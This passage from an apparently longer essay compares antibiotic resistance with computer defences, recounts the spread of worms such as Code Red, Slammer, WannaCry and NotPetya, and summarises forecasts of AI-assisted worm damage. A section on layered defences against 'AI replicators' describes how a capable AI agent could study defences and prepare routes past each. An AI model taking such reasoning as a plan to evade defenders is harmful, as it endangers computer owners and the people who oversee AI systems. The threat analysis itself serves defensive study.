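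On Baym's plates, bacteria overcame a very high dose only when they could first adapt to a lower one. This suggests that a weak control can be worse than a strong one in one respect, because it lets partly resistant variants multiply. Doctors can't simply raise the dose, because too much of a drug harms the patient and the drug reaches some parts of the body better than others. But they can avoid prescribing antibiotics that won't help. The CDC estimates that American doctors' offices and emergency departments prescribe about 47 million unnecessary courses a year, about 30% of all the antibiotics they prescribe.

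Finally, a variant that escapes may not spread. *Staphylococcus aureus* that is fully resistant to vancomycin appeared in 2002, 44 years after the drug's release. By 2019, the CDC had recorded only 14 American cases and had never documented spread from one patient to another, so it removed the bacterium from its list of threats. Resistance often impairs bacteria, for example by slowing their growth, which can hold a variant back. But the impairment may not last, since many of the slow-growing mutants on Baym's plates gave rise to descendants that recovered normal growth and were still resistant.

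A control can be worth having even if it selects for the replicators that escape it. Antibiotics have saved millions of lives, and most people who died of resistant infections would have been no better off if the drugs had never existed. But a control that works well this year may be much weaker in ten years, so its early success is weak evidence of how long it will last.

### Why drugs work better in combination

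Doctors can make escape far less likely by using several drugs at once. If a fraction p1 of N bacteria resist one drug and a fraction p2 resist another, and the two kinds of resistance arise independently, the expected number that resist both is

N × p1 × p2

Isoniazid and rifampicin are the two main drugs for tuberculosis. Textbook figures suggest that about one tuberculosis bacterium in a million resists isoniazid and one in 100 million resists rifampicin. In a patient carrying a billion of the bacteria, about 1,000 would survive isoniazid alone and about ten would survive rifampicin alone. The expected number that survive both is 10^9 × 10^-6 × 10^-8 = 10^-5, so only about one such patient in 100,000 would have a bacterium resistant to both.

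This works only if the patient takes the drugs together. Suppose the doctor gives isoniazid first and switches to rifampicin when it stops working. By then the 1,000 survivors may have multiplied back to a billion, all of them resistant to isoniazid. About ten of these will also resist rifampicin, and they can multiply after the switch. In this simple model, patients who take the drugs in turn almost always end up with bacteria resistant to both, compared with one in 100,000 patients who take them together.

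In the late 1940s, doctors began treating tuberculosis with streptomycin, the first effective drug against it. Many patients improved for a few months and then relapsed with resistant bacteria. Adding a second drug prevented much of this resistance, and standard treatment now begins with several drugs.

Drug combinations can restrain even a replicator that mutates as fast as HIV. In an untreated patient, the virus makes billions of copies of itself a day, with frequent errors, so mutants that resist any single drug probably exist before treatment starts. When patients took some drugs alone, resistance appeared within weeks. Combinations of three or more drugs, in use since the mid-1990s, have suppressed the virus for decades in many patients who take them reliably. They almost stop the virus from copying itself, so few new mutants arise. HIV still survives in dormant cells and usually returns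 if the patient stops treatment.

#### How combinations fail

Drug combinations fail when bacteria can encounter the drugs one at a time. A patient may stop taking some of the pills, or a clinic may run out of one drug. If the bacteria already resist one drug in a pair, the patient is in effect taking only the other, and the bacteria can become resistant to that too.

Such failures can be serious. The *Lancet* study found that annual deaths attributable to multidrug-resistant tuberculosis rose by more than 25,000 between 1990 and 2021. In the United States, the CDC counted only 847 cases of drug-resistant tuberculosis a year and judged the number stable.

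Rare failures also add up across a large population. About ten million people develop tuberculosis each year. If each carried a billion bacteria, and so had a one-in-100,000 chance of carrying one resistant to both drugs, about 100 people would have such a bacterium before treatment began. Resistant bacteria could then spread from them to people who had never taken either drug. Adding a third drug to which resistance arises independently would make bacteria that resist the whole combination much rarer.

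The multiplication is also valid only if the drugs fail independently. If one pump can expel both drugs, a single mutation may make a bacterium resistant to both, and a single plasmid can carry resistance genes for both. Combinations therefore work better when resistance to one drug doesn't bring resistance to another. They have an advantage against tuberculosis in this respect because its bacteria become resistant almost entirely through mutation, not gene transfer.

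A single drug can sometimes act like a combination of drugs by attacking bacteria in two ways. In laboratory experiments, several dangerous hospital bacteria developed only limited resistance to three candidate antibiotics that each disrupt the cell membrane and block a second process.

### Why vaccines have met less resistance

Pathogens have evolved resistance to vaccines much less often than to drugs. The smallpox vaccine remained effective until the disease was eradicated, and measles vaccines still work after more than 60 years.

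One reason is that vaccination prepares the immune system to attack an infection while it is still small, whereas a drug usually reaches one that has already grown large. If one bacterium in a million can escape, an infection of a billion contains about 1,000 that can. An exposure to 100 bacteria has only about a one in 10,000 chance of including one. A vaccine that stops people from passing on the disease also leaves the pathogen with fewer hosts in which to mutate.

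Another reason is that a vaccine usually prompts the body to make many different antibodies, which attach to different parts of the pathogen. The pathogen may then need several changes at once to escape, as it does with a drug combination. Influenza vaccines are an exception. Much of their protection depends on a few surface proteins that the virus can change and still spread, so manufacturers have to update the vaccines regularly.

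Vaccines also help against drug resistance, because they work just as well against bacteria that resist antibiotics, and people who don't fall ill don't need antibiotics that would select for more resistance. Among children under five, deaths attributable to resistant *Streptococcus pneumoniae* fell from 158,000 in 1990 to 35,100 in 2021. The *Lancet* study notes that this coincided with widespread vaccination and better sanitation, so vaccines probably account for only part of the drop. Among people aged five and older, these deaths rose from 100,000 to 120,000, perhaps because fewer older adults get the vaccine and their immune systems respond to it less strongly.

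### Layered defences against AI replicators

The arithmetic of drug combinations also applies to computer defences. Suppose two defences each miss 1% of the variants of an AI replicator. If they fail independently, only 0.01% of variants get past both. But if half of the variants that get past the first also get past the second, 0.5% get past both, which is 50 times as many. Two scanners built on the same AI model might well share many blind spots. A scanner and an offline backup would probably share fewer, because the backup doesn't depend on recognising the replicator.

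A replicator could also adapt more easily if it met the defences one at a time. Poorly protected computers could act like the intermediate bands on Baym's plates, since a replicator could multiply there and adapt to one defence before it met the next. Hospitals with strong protection would then be less secure if millions of home devices had only some of the same defences. Acting early would help, as it does with vaccines, because fewer copies produce fewer variants.

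But the arithmetic depends on variants arising by chance, and a capable AI agent might study both defences and prepare a way past each before it attacked. It might also copy a working method from an unrelated program, much as bacteria acquire plasmids. In either case, the chance of getting past both defences could be far higher than the product of the separate chances. Layered defences would still give defenders more opportunities to notice an attack, and some defences, such as disconnecting a machine, are hard to defeat by cleverness alone.

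Medicine fell behind largely because bacteria can adapt in days, while a new drug takes years to develop. Software developers can sometimes write a patch within days, so they start from a much better position. They could still fall behind if computer owners were slow to install the patch, or if an AI replicator found the next vulnerability before the developers did.

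## The internet worms of 2001 to 2004

The three best-studied internet worms of the early 2000s infected most of the machines they could reach because they spread faster than people could respond, even though a patch existed before each worm began to spread. The worms did not need to evolve to do this, whereas antibiotics became less effective because bacteria evolved resistance.

Machines infected by any of the three worms contacted addresses picked largely at random from the internet's 4.3 billion and infected any machine there that had the flaw the worm exploited. The random scanning also let researchers measure the outbreaks. CAIDA, a research group in San Diego that studies internet traffic, monitored a block of unused addresses that made up about 1/256 of the total. Ordinary users have no reason to contact such addresses, so a sudden rise in traffic there usually means a worm is spreading.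 CAIDA's David Moore worked on all the measurement studies below.

### Code Red

On 18 June 2001, the security company eEye announced a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The Code Red worm began to exploit the flaw on 12 July but spread slowly, because a programming mistake made every copy try the same addresses in the same order. A corrected version appeared on 19 July and infected 359,104 machines in less than 14 hours, according to Moore, Shannon and Brown in *Code-Red*.

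An infected machine sent about 11 probes a second, so one reached CAIDA's block every 23 seconds on average. The researchers counted a machine as infected once it had sent at least two probes to the block. The curve they fitted to the outbreak implies a doubling time of about 26 minutes, while a later paper by Moore and others gives 37 minutes.

The outbreak stopped at midnight Greenwich time because the worm's author had programmed it to switch from spreading to attacking a White House website. Its growth had already slowed as targets ran out, and defenders had cleaned or disconnected only a few machines by then.

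The author had also programmed the worm to resume spreading on 1 August, and the news media warned people. From 24 July, the researchers checked 10,000 randomly chosen machines from the first outbreak each day to see whether their owners had installed the patch. In the last week of July, the number of patched machines rose by an average of only 1.5% a day. The worm returned on schedule and infected about 275,000 machines by midnight. The patched share rose sharply only after that, from 32% to 64%.

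Patching a third of the machines achieved little because a random-scanning worm's growth rate is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines. If that number falls by 32%, the doubling time rises by about half, for example from 37 minutes to 54, and the worm can still infect nearly all the remaining vulnerable machines within a day.

Many owners may not have known they had anything to patch. The number of infected machines rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the evening. Web servers normally run all night, so Moore and colleagues suspect that many of the infected machines were office computers whose users didn't know they were running web server software.

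### Slammer

Slammer began to spread early on 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, although a patch had been available for six months. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines.

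The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. The true number was higher, because a mistake in the worm's random-number generator meant that many copies never probed the monitored addresses.

Slammer was fast because it was tiny. The whole worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet of data, and an infected machine could send out packets without waiting for replies. Early in the outbreak, the average infected machine sent about 4,000 probes a second. With 75,000 targets among 4.3 billion addresses, it would find a vulnerable machine about every 14 seconds:

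4.3 billion / (4,000 × 75,000) ≈ 14 seconds

This gives a doubling time of about ten seconds, close to the measured 8.5.

#### Why it took ten minutes

Going from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings (log2(75,000) ≈ 16.2), or just over two minutes of unchecked growth at 8.5 seconds per doubling. Even on the logistic curve, the worm would have infected 90% of its targets after about two minutes and 45 seconds.

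Most of the remaining delay came from overloaded networks. After about three minutes, Slammer was sending more than 55 million probes a second, and the rate then levelled off. About 14,000 machines could have produced that much traffic if each had kept sending at the early average rate per machine. The tens of thousands of machines infected later mostly competed with them for the same connections.

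Many network operators had begun to block Slammer's packets within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards. Conditions for blocking were close to ideal, because the packets were easy to recognise and used a channel that little else depended on. If Slammer had used the channel that carries web pages, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm. But the filters only relieved the congestion. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the earliest filters came long after the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine.

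Defenders would have had to stop Slammer within about 80 seconds to keep it to 750 machines, about 1% of its eventual total. Kurzweil predicted that people would fight a lethal replicator with efforts "hundreds of times more intense". If a one-hour response were made a hundred times faster, it would take 36 seconds, which would have been quick enough. But adding more people can't make a response that fast, because somebody still has to notice the attack, work out what it is and decide what to block.

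Wider use of the patch would have reduced the damage, but it would not have given people enough time to stop the worm. If the owners of nine in ten of the infected machines had installed it, the doubling time would have risen tenfold, to 85 seconds. On the logistic curve, the worm would still have reached 90% of the other 7,500 machines in about 23 minutes.

Slammer's author had not programmed it to damage anything, but its traffic disrupted cash machines and emergency-call terminals and led airlines to cancel flights. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, told SpaceDaily that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. Moore and colleagues also point out that a worm could stop sending probes once it had infected everything. Identifying it might then take hours or days, and people might never find many of the infected machines.

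### Witty

Witty did carry a destructive program. It exploited a flaw in firewall products sold by Internet Security Systems, which announced the flaw and released corrected versions on 18 March 2004. The worm began to spread the next evening.

Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, counted 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds and 160 after half a minute. Random probing could not have found that many that quickly, so whoever released the worm must have prepared a set of machines in advance. Starting from 160 machines instead of one saved about seven doublings. The worm reached most of its roughly 12,000 possible victims in about 45 minutes.

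That total may be too low. In *Witty once more* (2004), Mikko, a researcher at the security company F-Secure, argued that many machines had corrupted themselves before anyone could detect them, and that others were behind additional firewalls that hid their traffic.

After every 20,000 probes, an infected machine overwrote a random part of its own hard disk. At the average probing speed, this happened about once a minute until the machine crashed. Any overwritten file without a backup was lost permanently. Within 12 hours, half of the infected machines had stopped spreading the worm. Shannon and Moore attribute this mainly to crashes, although filtering and cleaning also helped.

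eWeek's *Fast-Moving Worm Crashes Computers* quoted an analysis predicting that Witty would eventually die out because it was destroying the systems it infected. Myxoma virus had a similar problem, but Witty needed most of its hosts for less than an hour. The worm reached nearly all of its targets before the crashes had removed many copies.

Witty's victims were also more careful than most computer users, since they had installed firewall software. Shannon and Moore concluded from this that relying on users to install patches "has failed spectacularly". It failed against Slammer because users didn't install a patch that had been available for six months, and against Witty because they had only about a day to install one.

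### What ended each outbreak

| Outbreak | Patch available | Machines infected | Time to reach most targets | Why the spread slowed or stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | 23 days earlier | 359,104 | under 14 hours | Targets ran low, then a built-in stop |
| Code Red, August 2001 | 36 days earlier | about 275,000 | under a day | Targets ran low |
| Slammer, January 2003 | six months earlier | at least 74,856 | about 10 minutes | Overloaded networks, then few targets left |
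| Witty, March 2004 | one day earlier | about 12,000 | about 45 minutes | Few targets left, then crashed machines |

In these outbreaks, defenders never pushed the reproduction number below 1 before the worm had reached most of its targets, but new infections fell anyway. Patches probably explain why Code Red infected about a quarter fewer machines in August than in July, but they didn't stop the second outbreak.

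CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that began exploiting the same flaw on 4 August, was more dangerous than Code Red because it left infected machines open to remote control. Defenders were fortunate that this worm too had an end date, 1 October, built in by its author.

### How fast an automatic defence would have to be

If people are too slow to block a worm, automatic defences could do it. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues used simulations to work out how quickly such defences would have to act. The simulated worm resembled Code Red. It could infect 360,000 machines, and each infected machine sent ten probes a second. They counted a defence as successful if it kept infections to no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours in at least 95% of the simulated outbreaks.

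The researchers compared two methods, at first assuming that the whole internet used them. One method blocks all traffic from each machine known to be infected. It had to act within 20 minutes of each infection, about how long an infected machine takes to find its first victim. If it acts sooner, the reproduction number falls below 1 and the outbreak dies out.

The other method recognises the worm's code and blocks it wherever it appears. Identifying the worm once then protects every machine, so this method could take up to two hours and still work. But it would work less well against a worm whose copies all looked different.

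Against a faster worm that sends 1,000 probes a second, even the second method has to work within two minutes. Slammer sent probes faster than that but had fewer targets. These differences roughly cancel out, so by the same model a defence against Slammer would also have had about two minutes.

Blocking was also less effective when only some networks did it. The 40 largest networks could keep infections from the Code Red-like worm below 5% by blocking it, if they reacted within two hours. Against a worm ten times faster, even the 100 largest could not keep infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted.

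An infected machine that sends 100 probes a second would find about 720 vulnerable machines in a day if all of them were still uninfected. The 100 largest networks carried about 99% of the routes between vulnerable machines. If those networks blocked the worm on all of these routes, each infected machine would still reach about seven others a day. The reproduction number would stay above one, so the outbreak would keep growing.

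Stuart Staniford, Vern Paxson and Nicholas Weaver had warned in 2002 that a well-designed worm could attack most vulnerable machines in well under an hour, and possibly in less than 15 minutes (Bradner 2003). Slammer took about ten minutes. The three had also suggested that a worm with prior knowledge of every target could infect a million machines in under 30 seconds. In 2004 they and Moore wrote that they had "grossly over-estimated" that time, according to an abstract quoted in Granneman's *The math behind Flash Worms*. In their new simulation, the worm reached 95% of a million machines in about half a second.

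### The defences that lasted

The most important improvements came after the outbreaks and didn't depend on recognising a particular worm. In August 2003 another worm, Blaster, attacked Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before. Within days, Microsoft said it would change the firewall settings on new copies of Windows XP, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003).

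A year later Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a major free update to Windows XP. It turned on the firewall in almost all configurations, according to CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004). The firewall blocks incoming traffic unless the computer requested it or the user allowed it, so a worm's random probe usually fails even if the software behind the firewall has an undiscovered flaw. One aim of the service pack was to reduce the damage from worms on computers without the latest updates, according to Microsoft's Riley in *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2*.

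The update also added memory protection. Code Red, Slammer and Witty all exploited buffer overflows, in which a program receives more data than it has set aside space for and the excess spills into other parts of its memory. An attacker can use this to run their own instructions on the computer. Microsoft worked with the chipmakers Intel and AMD to mark areas of memory from which the processor should not run code, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *XP SP2* (2004). The protection required a processor that supported it, and users could turn it off if it interfered with older programs.

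Microsoft had originally planned to turn on automatic updates by default, according to eWeek's *Windows XP SP2*, but it settled for making users choose. Even this had a large effect. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that the share of Windows XP users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%. In 2003, Microsoft had also begun releasing patches on a regular schedule, explicitly in response to worms.

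Governments improved their emergency response too. The United States had funded a computer emergency team since the Morris worm of 1988, which infected several thousand machines. In 2003 it set up a national team, US-CERT, which urged people to install Service Pack 2 and turn on automatic updates. Such a team can't stop an outbreak that spreads in ten minutes, but it can help people clean up afterwards and prepare for the next one.

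Major worm attacks became much rarer after 2005. Halstead and Righetti conclude that better security had made them too difficult for less skilled attackers. They consider the attack records weak evidence by themselves, because attacks are included based on damage estimates that nobody can verify. But they also cite a study that found the average effort needed to write malicious software rose from about one person-month to ten between 2000 and 2018. Capable attackers could still cause enormous damage, as they did with WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017.

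### Were the defenders in time?

The history of these worms supports Kurzweil and Boudry on one point, since the internet survived and defenders made it considerably harder to attack. A firewall that is on by default protects even against worms that nobody has written yet, whereas the rabbits' resistance to myxoma could not protect them against new diseases.

But defenders improved their protections between outbreaks and seldom during one. Boudry writes that they update their protections "long before every computer in the world is infected". That was true of these worms mainly because most computers didn't run the vulnerable software. Among those that did, nearly all the infections happened before defenders responded effectively.

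People can apply the lessons of one outbreak to the next only if they survive the first. These worms were survivable partly because the people who wrote them didn't try to do much damage. Of the 13 major worms that Halstead and Righetti list from 1999 to 2004, only two destroyed data. Witty, which was too small to make their list, spread quickly and also destroyed data. If Slammer had carried a similar program, an hour's delay in blocking it would have destroyed many organisations' databases, and a better firewall the following year would not have restored them.

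An AI replicator that had to copy a large model would spread much more slowly than Slammer. A 100-gigabyte model is about 250 million times larger than Slammer, and would take more than two hours to send over a connection that could carry tens of thousands of copies of Slammer every second. That would give people more time to respond, but perhaps not enough. Sixteen days passed before most of Code Red's victims had fixed the flaw, and a replicator that doubled every three hours could grow from one copy to a million in two and a half days.

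## WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017

In 2017, more than a decade after the reforms to Windows, the worms WannaCry and NotPetya spread through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. They were among the most costly cyberattacks on record. WannaCry largely stopped when a researcher found an off switch that its authors had left in the code. NotPetya ran out of victims because its authors had not programmed it to search the internet for more.

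### A patch that many computers did not have

The US National Security Agency (NSA) knew of the flaw by 2012. According to press reports cited by Halstead and Righetti, its analysts spent nearly a year finding it and writing code to exploit it. The code, called EternalBlue, gave an attacker full control of a Windows machine without the user clicking on anything. The NSA used EternalBlue for at least five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only in early 2017, after hackers calling themselves the Shadow Brokers had stolen the code.

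| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry attacks | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya attacks | 105 |

About 400 million computers were vulnerable before the patch came out. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that it took around 100 days for half of users to install a typical patch. If Windows users were still that slow in 2017, most of those computers were vulnerable when WannaCry arrived, and about half were when NotPetya followed.

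### WannaCry and the English hospitals

WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. The United States has charged three North Koreans with making it. Like Code Red, it spread by trying random internet addresses, and it infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours.

Before encrypting any files, each copy of WannaCry tried to reach a gibberish web address, and it left the files alone if it found a live page there. Seven hours into the attack, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address for a small fee. Encryption then slowed to a fraction of its earlier rate. It didn't stop completely, perhaps partly because some network operators blocked the address, unwittingly preventing copies on their networks from reaching it.

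It isn't clear why WannaCry's creators included the kill switch. Hutchins thinks the worm may have escaped before they meant to release it, and other mistakes in the code fit that explanation. They had no way to tell which victims had paid, and they collected only about $250,000.

England's National Health Service (NHS) was one of the best-known victims. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the local bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 trusts out of devices. The other 46 reported no infection, but many were disrupted, for example because they shut down email and other systems as a precaution. The worm also hit 595 family doctors' practices. NHS England estimated that the attack led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments, and five hospital trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

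The NHS's technology agency, NHS Digital, warned organisations in March and April to install the patch. But the agency could not force them to act, and the Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether they had. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have patched them. According to ICO's *NHS cyber attack*, Amyas Morse, who headed the National Audit Office, called the attack "relatively unsophisticated" and said basic security practice could have prevented it.

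The emergency response was slow compared with the worm. The attack began in the morning, but NHS England declared a major incident only at 4 pm and activated its emergency plans at 6:45 pm. One study suggests that WannaCry doubled about every 1.2 hours, so it could have grown nearly fivefold between those two decisions. Hutchins triggered the kill switch that evening. Of the 34 trusts that WannaCry locked out, 29 were in the north, the Midlands or the east of England, which NHS England believes the worm reached first. The switch therefore probably spared many hospitals in the rest of the country.

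### NotPetya and the server in Ghana

Russian hackers created NotPetya to damage Ukraine. They tampered with M.E.Doc, an accounting program used by about 80% of Ukrainian firms, and the worm spread from there through each firm's internal network. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims couldn't decrypt their files even if they paid, so anyone without a backup lost them permanently.

The patch gave only partial protection. NotPetya used EternalBlue and another stolen NSA exploit against unpatched machines, but it also collected passwords from the machines it infected and used them to enter patched ones. A user who had patched their computer could therefore still lose it because a colleague had not patched theirs. This is the reverse of treating an infection with two drugs, because the attacker had two methods and blocking one was not enough.

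A Ukrainian official said NotPetya wiped a tenth of the country's computers, half of them beyond recovery. It also reached companies abroad, including in Russia, through their Ukrainian offices. The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in Ukraine. Bekker (2018) writes in *Inside a Domain Controller Nightmare* that NotPetya halted Maersk's global operations.

Maersk had backups of almost all its individual servers, three to seven days old, according to a passage from *Wired* quoted in *sobering account of the notpetya cyberattack* (2018). But it had no separate backup of its domain controllers, the servers that hold a map of the network and control who may use which system. About 150 domain controllers constantly copied their data to one another. This would have protected the data if one server had broken down or one office had burned down, but NotPetya could attack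 all the controllers at once.

One Maersk controller, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had knocked it offline just before the attack, according to The Cipher Brief's *ruminations on the most devastating cyber attack in history*. The office's internet connection was so slow that sending the data to Britain would have taken days, and none of its staff had a British visa. So an employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and handed it to a colleague at the airport, who took it to London (Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) quotes the account). Maersk rebuilt about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers and put its losses at $250 million to $300 million, according to Business Knowledge's *Maersk’s NotPetya Meltdown*.

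How lucky Maersk was depends on how often such servers are offline. If each of the 150 had an independent 1% chance of being offline when the attack hit, the chance that at least one would escape was 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%. With a 0.1% chance for each, the chance that at least one would escape was only about 14%. Maersk would not have had to rely on luck if it had kept one up-to-date copy permanently offline.

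### What the worms cost, and what they could have cost

In their report for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya caused about $10 billion of economic damage and WannaCry about $1 billion. They found only one academic study of NotPetya's cost that explained its method. It counted $1.8 billion of losses at eight infected firms outside Ukraine and a $7.3 billion drop in revenue among companies that depended on them. The total could be too high, because competitors may have gained some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies. A cruder calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's estimate of the damage in Ukraine, gives only $2.6 billion.

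The figure for WannaCry is less certain. Halstead and Righetti estimate about $1 billion by scaling up from losses of £6 million in English hospitals. If each WannaCry infection had cost as much as a NotPetya infection, the total would have been about $4 billion, which they treat as an upper limit.

They also estimate what the worst versions of these worms could have done in 2017, using four methods.

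| Assumption | Damage |
|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| The whole world loses the same share of GDP as Ukraine did | $408 billion |
| The whole world loses the same share of computers as Ukraine did | $25 billion |
| Scenarios for a similar worm by the insurance market Lloyd's | $85 billion to $193 billion |

The first method is the least convincing. If WannaCry doubled every 1.2 hours, it would have doubled fewer than six times in seven hours, so it would have needed about 4,000 infected machines at the start to reach 230,000. If it started with fewer, it must have grown faster at first and then slowed, and it might have slowed further. The third figure seems to contain an arithmetic error. Replacing 5% of the world's two billion computers at $500 each would cost $50 billion, twice the amount given.

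Halstead and Righetti also expect that defenders would have disconnected machines if the attack had gone on longer. Damage probably isn't proportional to infections, since a company with a tenth of its computers infected may have to stop work entirely. They estimate a worst case of around $100 billion, close to the lower Lloyd's scenarios. In those scenarios the worm arrives by email and encrypts tens of millions of computers, so a worm that could spread without any action by users might spread further.

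#### How much was luck?

Small changes would have made both attacks much worse. WannaCry's developers could have left out the kill switch, and NotPetya's could have let it use EternalBlue to spread between networks. A third worm, EternalRocks, appeared about a month after the leak and used seven of the stolen NSA tools. It had no destructive payload, and its developer shut it down within weeks of the media noticing it.

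Luck was only part of the explanation. The NSA had warned Microsoft, so the patch was ready before the leak, and Microsoft says WannaCry infected no known computer running Windows 10, then its newest version. Some of the luck was bad, since the attacks might never have happened if the NSA had kept its tools secure.

Still, two attacks are weak evidence of the average cost of such worms. Suppose that each major worm has a one in five chance of causing $100 billion of damage and otherwise causes $5 billion. The average is then $24 billion, but there is a 64% chance that the first two worms will each cause only $5 billion, and an estimate based on those two would be almost five times too low. This weakens Boudry's argument from decades of malware without a truly catastrophic outcome, because the worst attacks could easily have gone differently.

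### Individuals stopped launching major worms

The evidence that defences improved is stronger. Halstead and Righetti classify 17 major worms by who launched them, using researcher Tom Johansmeyer's dataset covering 1998 to 2023.

| Period | Individuals | Non-state groups | States | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2004 | 8 (5 uncertain) | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2005–2009 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010–2023 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

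The dataset depends on unreliable damage estimates, but the prices of exploits also suggest that attacks have become harder. One broker's highest offer rose from $3 million in 2019 to at least $7 million. That could partly be because break-ins have become more profitable. But attackers today would probably have to combine three or four exploits to get the full control of a computer that EternalBlue gave by itself. In a six-month contest that began in 2016, Google offered $200,000 for a way into Android phones using only the owner's phone number and email address, and received no viable entries.

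Building a damaging worm takes more than an exploit. Once EternalBlue was public, anyone could download it, but no lone hacker is known to have turned it into a worm as damaging as WannaCry. Lone hackers had only a few months before most machines were patched, so this may show only that they were too slow.

Better security therefore kept most individuals from launching major worms for years, but it did little to limit the damage once a state's tools became public.

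### If AI could write the exploits

To find out how much AI could weaken this barrier, Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people who have excelled in forecasting tournaments. The survey covered "elite exploits" similar to EternalBlue, which need no user action, let an attacker run code remotely with at least administrator privileges, and work on more than ten million systems. Respondents were asked to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write such an exploit within three months of full-time work. By default, they were to assume the AI was an open-weight model without safeguards.

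The researchers invited 33 people and paid participants about $700 on average. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts responded in July and August 2025, although two experts completed only a shorter version. In a second round that winter, 13 superforecasters but only four experts took part. Respondents received a 16-page briefing that left out the researchers' own estimates. The table gives the median first-round answers for worms that damage data.

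| Forecast for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, with AI help | 41% | 15% |
| Increase over a world without further AI progress | 3.5 times | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all such worms, without further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms, with AI help | $67 billion | $33 billion |

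The sample of experts was small, and it was not representative because the researchers recruited people who were easy to reach. Some of the experts had commented on drafts of the report. Nobody can check most of the forecasts, because they depend on a hypothetical result. Halstead and Righetti themselves find the $10 billion and $15 billion figures implausible, since major worms have caused only about $1 billion of damage a year on average since 2009. The relative increases are probably more informative than the dollar amounts.

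#### A model of who would attack

Halstead and Righetti also calculated the risk from its parts. They divided attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class they estimated a probability p that its members could and would launch a data-damaging worm in a given year. The chance of at least one attack is then

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)(1 − p4)(1 − p5)

Multiplying the authors' median estimates gives about 2.9% a year for the most capable states, 1.3% for states such as North Korea, 0.1% for criminal groups and almost nothing for individuals. The total is about 4% a year, nearly all of it from states. In the AI scenario, the model's estimate of the extra damage from the first major attack is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

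The model may understate the danger from individuals, because it treats everyone in a class as equally capable. Survey respondents estimated that 10,000 to 100,000 professional hackers work alone. If a quarter of them could write elite exploits, that would be at least 2,500 people, and only one of them would have to build a worm and want to release it. Halstead and Righetti say it might have been better to include the number of attackers as a separate term. They also left out worms that change their own code after release, such as the AI-powered prototype that Scientific American says researchers built in an isolated virtual environment.

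#### Attackers may benefit first

AI can help attackers find flaws and write exploits, and it can help defenders find flaws and write patches. But it does less to get patches installed, since that depends largely on the people who run the computers. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect better AI to increase the risk for between two weeks and three months after its release, unless policymakers find ways to speed up patching. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* gives a similar warning about defenders who keep working at human speed.

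In the longer run, defenders have an advantage, because developers can use AI to fix flaws before they release software. Halstead and Righetti think this could start to help after 6 to 12 months, as new software replaces old. But they consider the long-run balance between attackers and defenders uncertain, because it also depends on how much new software people write and how many flaws AI keeps finding in it.

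The survey also covered two alternatives to releasing an open-weight model without safeguards. One was to keep the model private and train it to refuse dangerous requests. The other was to give selected defenders a four-month head start before the open release. The median respondent thought either would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted four months would be long enough.

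The median expert expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the report gives both sets of dates). Halstead and Righetti say these forecasts "now appear conservative", because respondents made them before Anthropic developed its Claude Mythos model in early 2026. Mythos produced working exploits for a set of flaws in Firefox 181 times, while an earlier Claude model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. None of the exploits Anthropic had described by mid-2026 met all the conditions for an elite exploit, but Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would meet the survey's threshold.

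Mythos also wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. In 2017, computer owners had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry arrived. Owners now sometimes patch much faster. In 2021, when attackers were already exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers, owners patched 80% of the servers within ten days. But even ten days is far too slow if an attack can begin within an hour of the patch's release.

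## The Shai-Hulud worm and the patching backlog of 2025 and 2026

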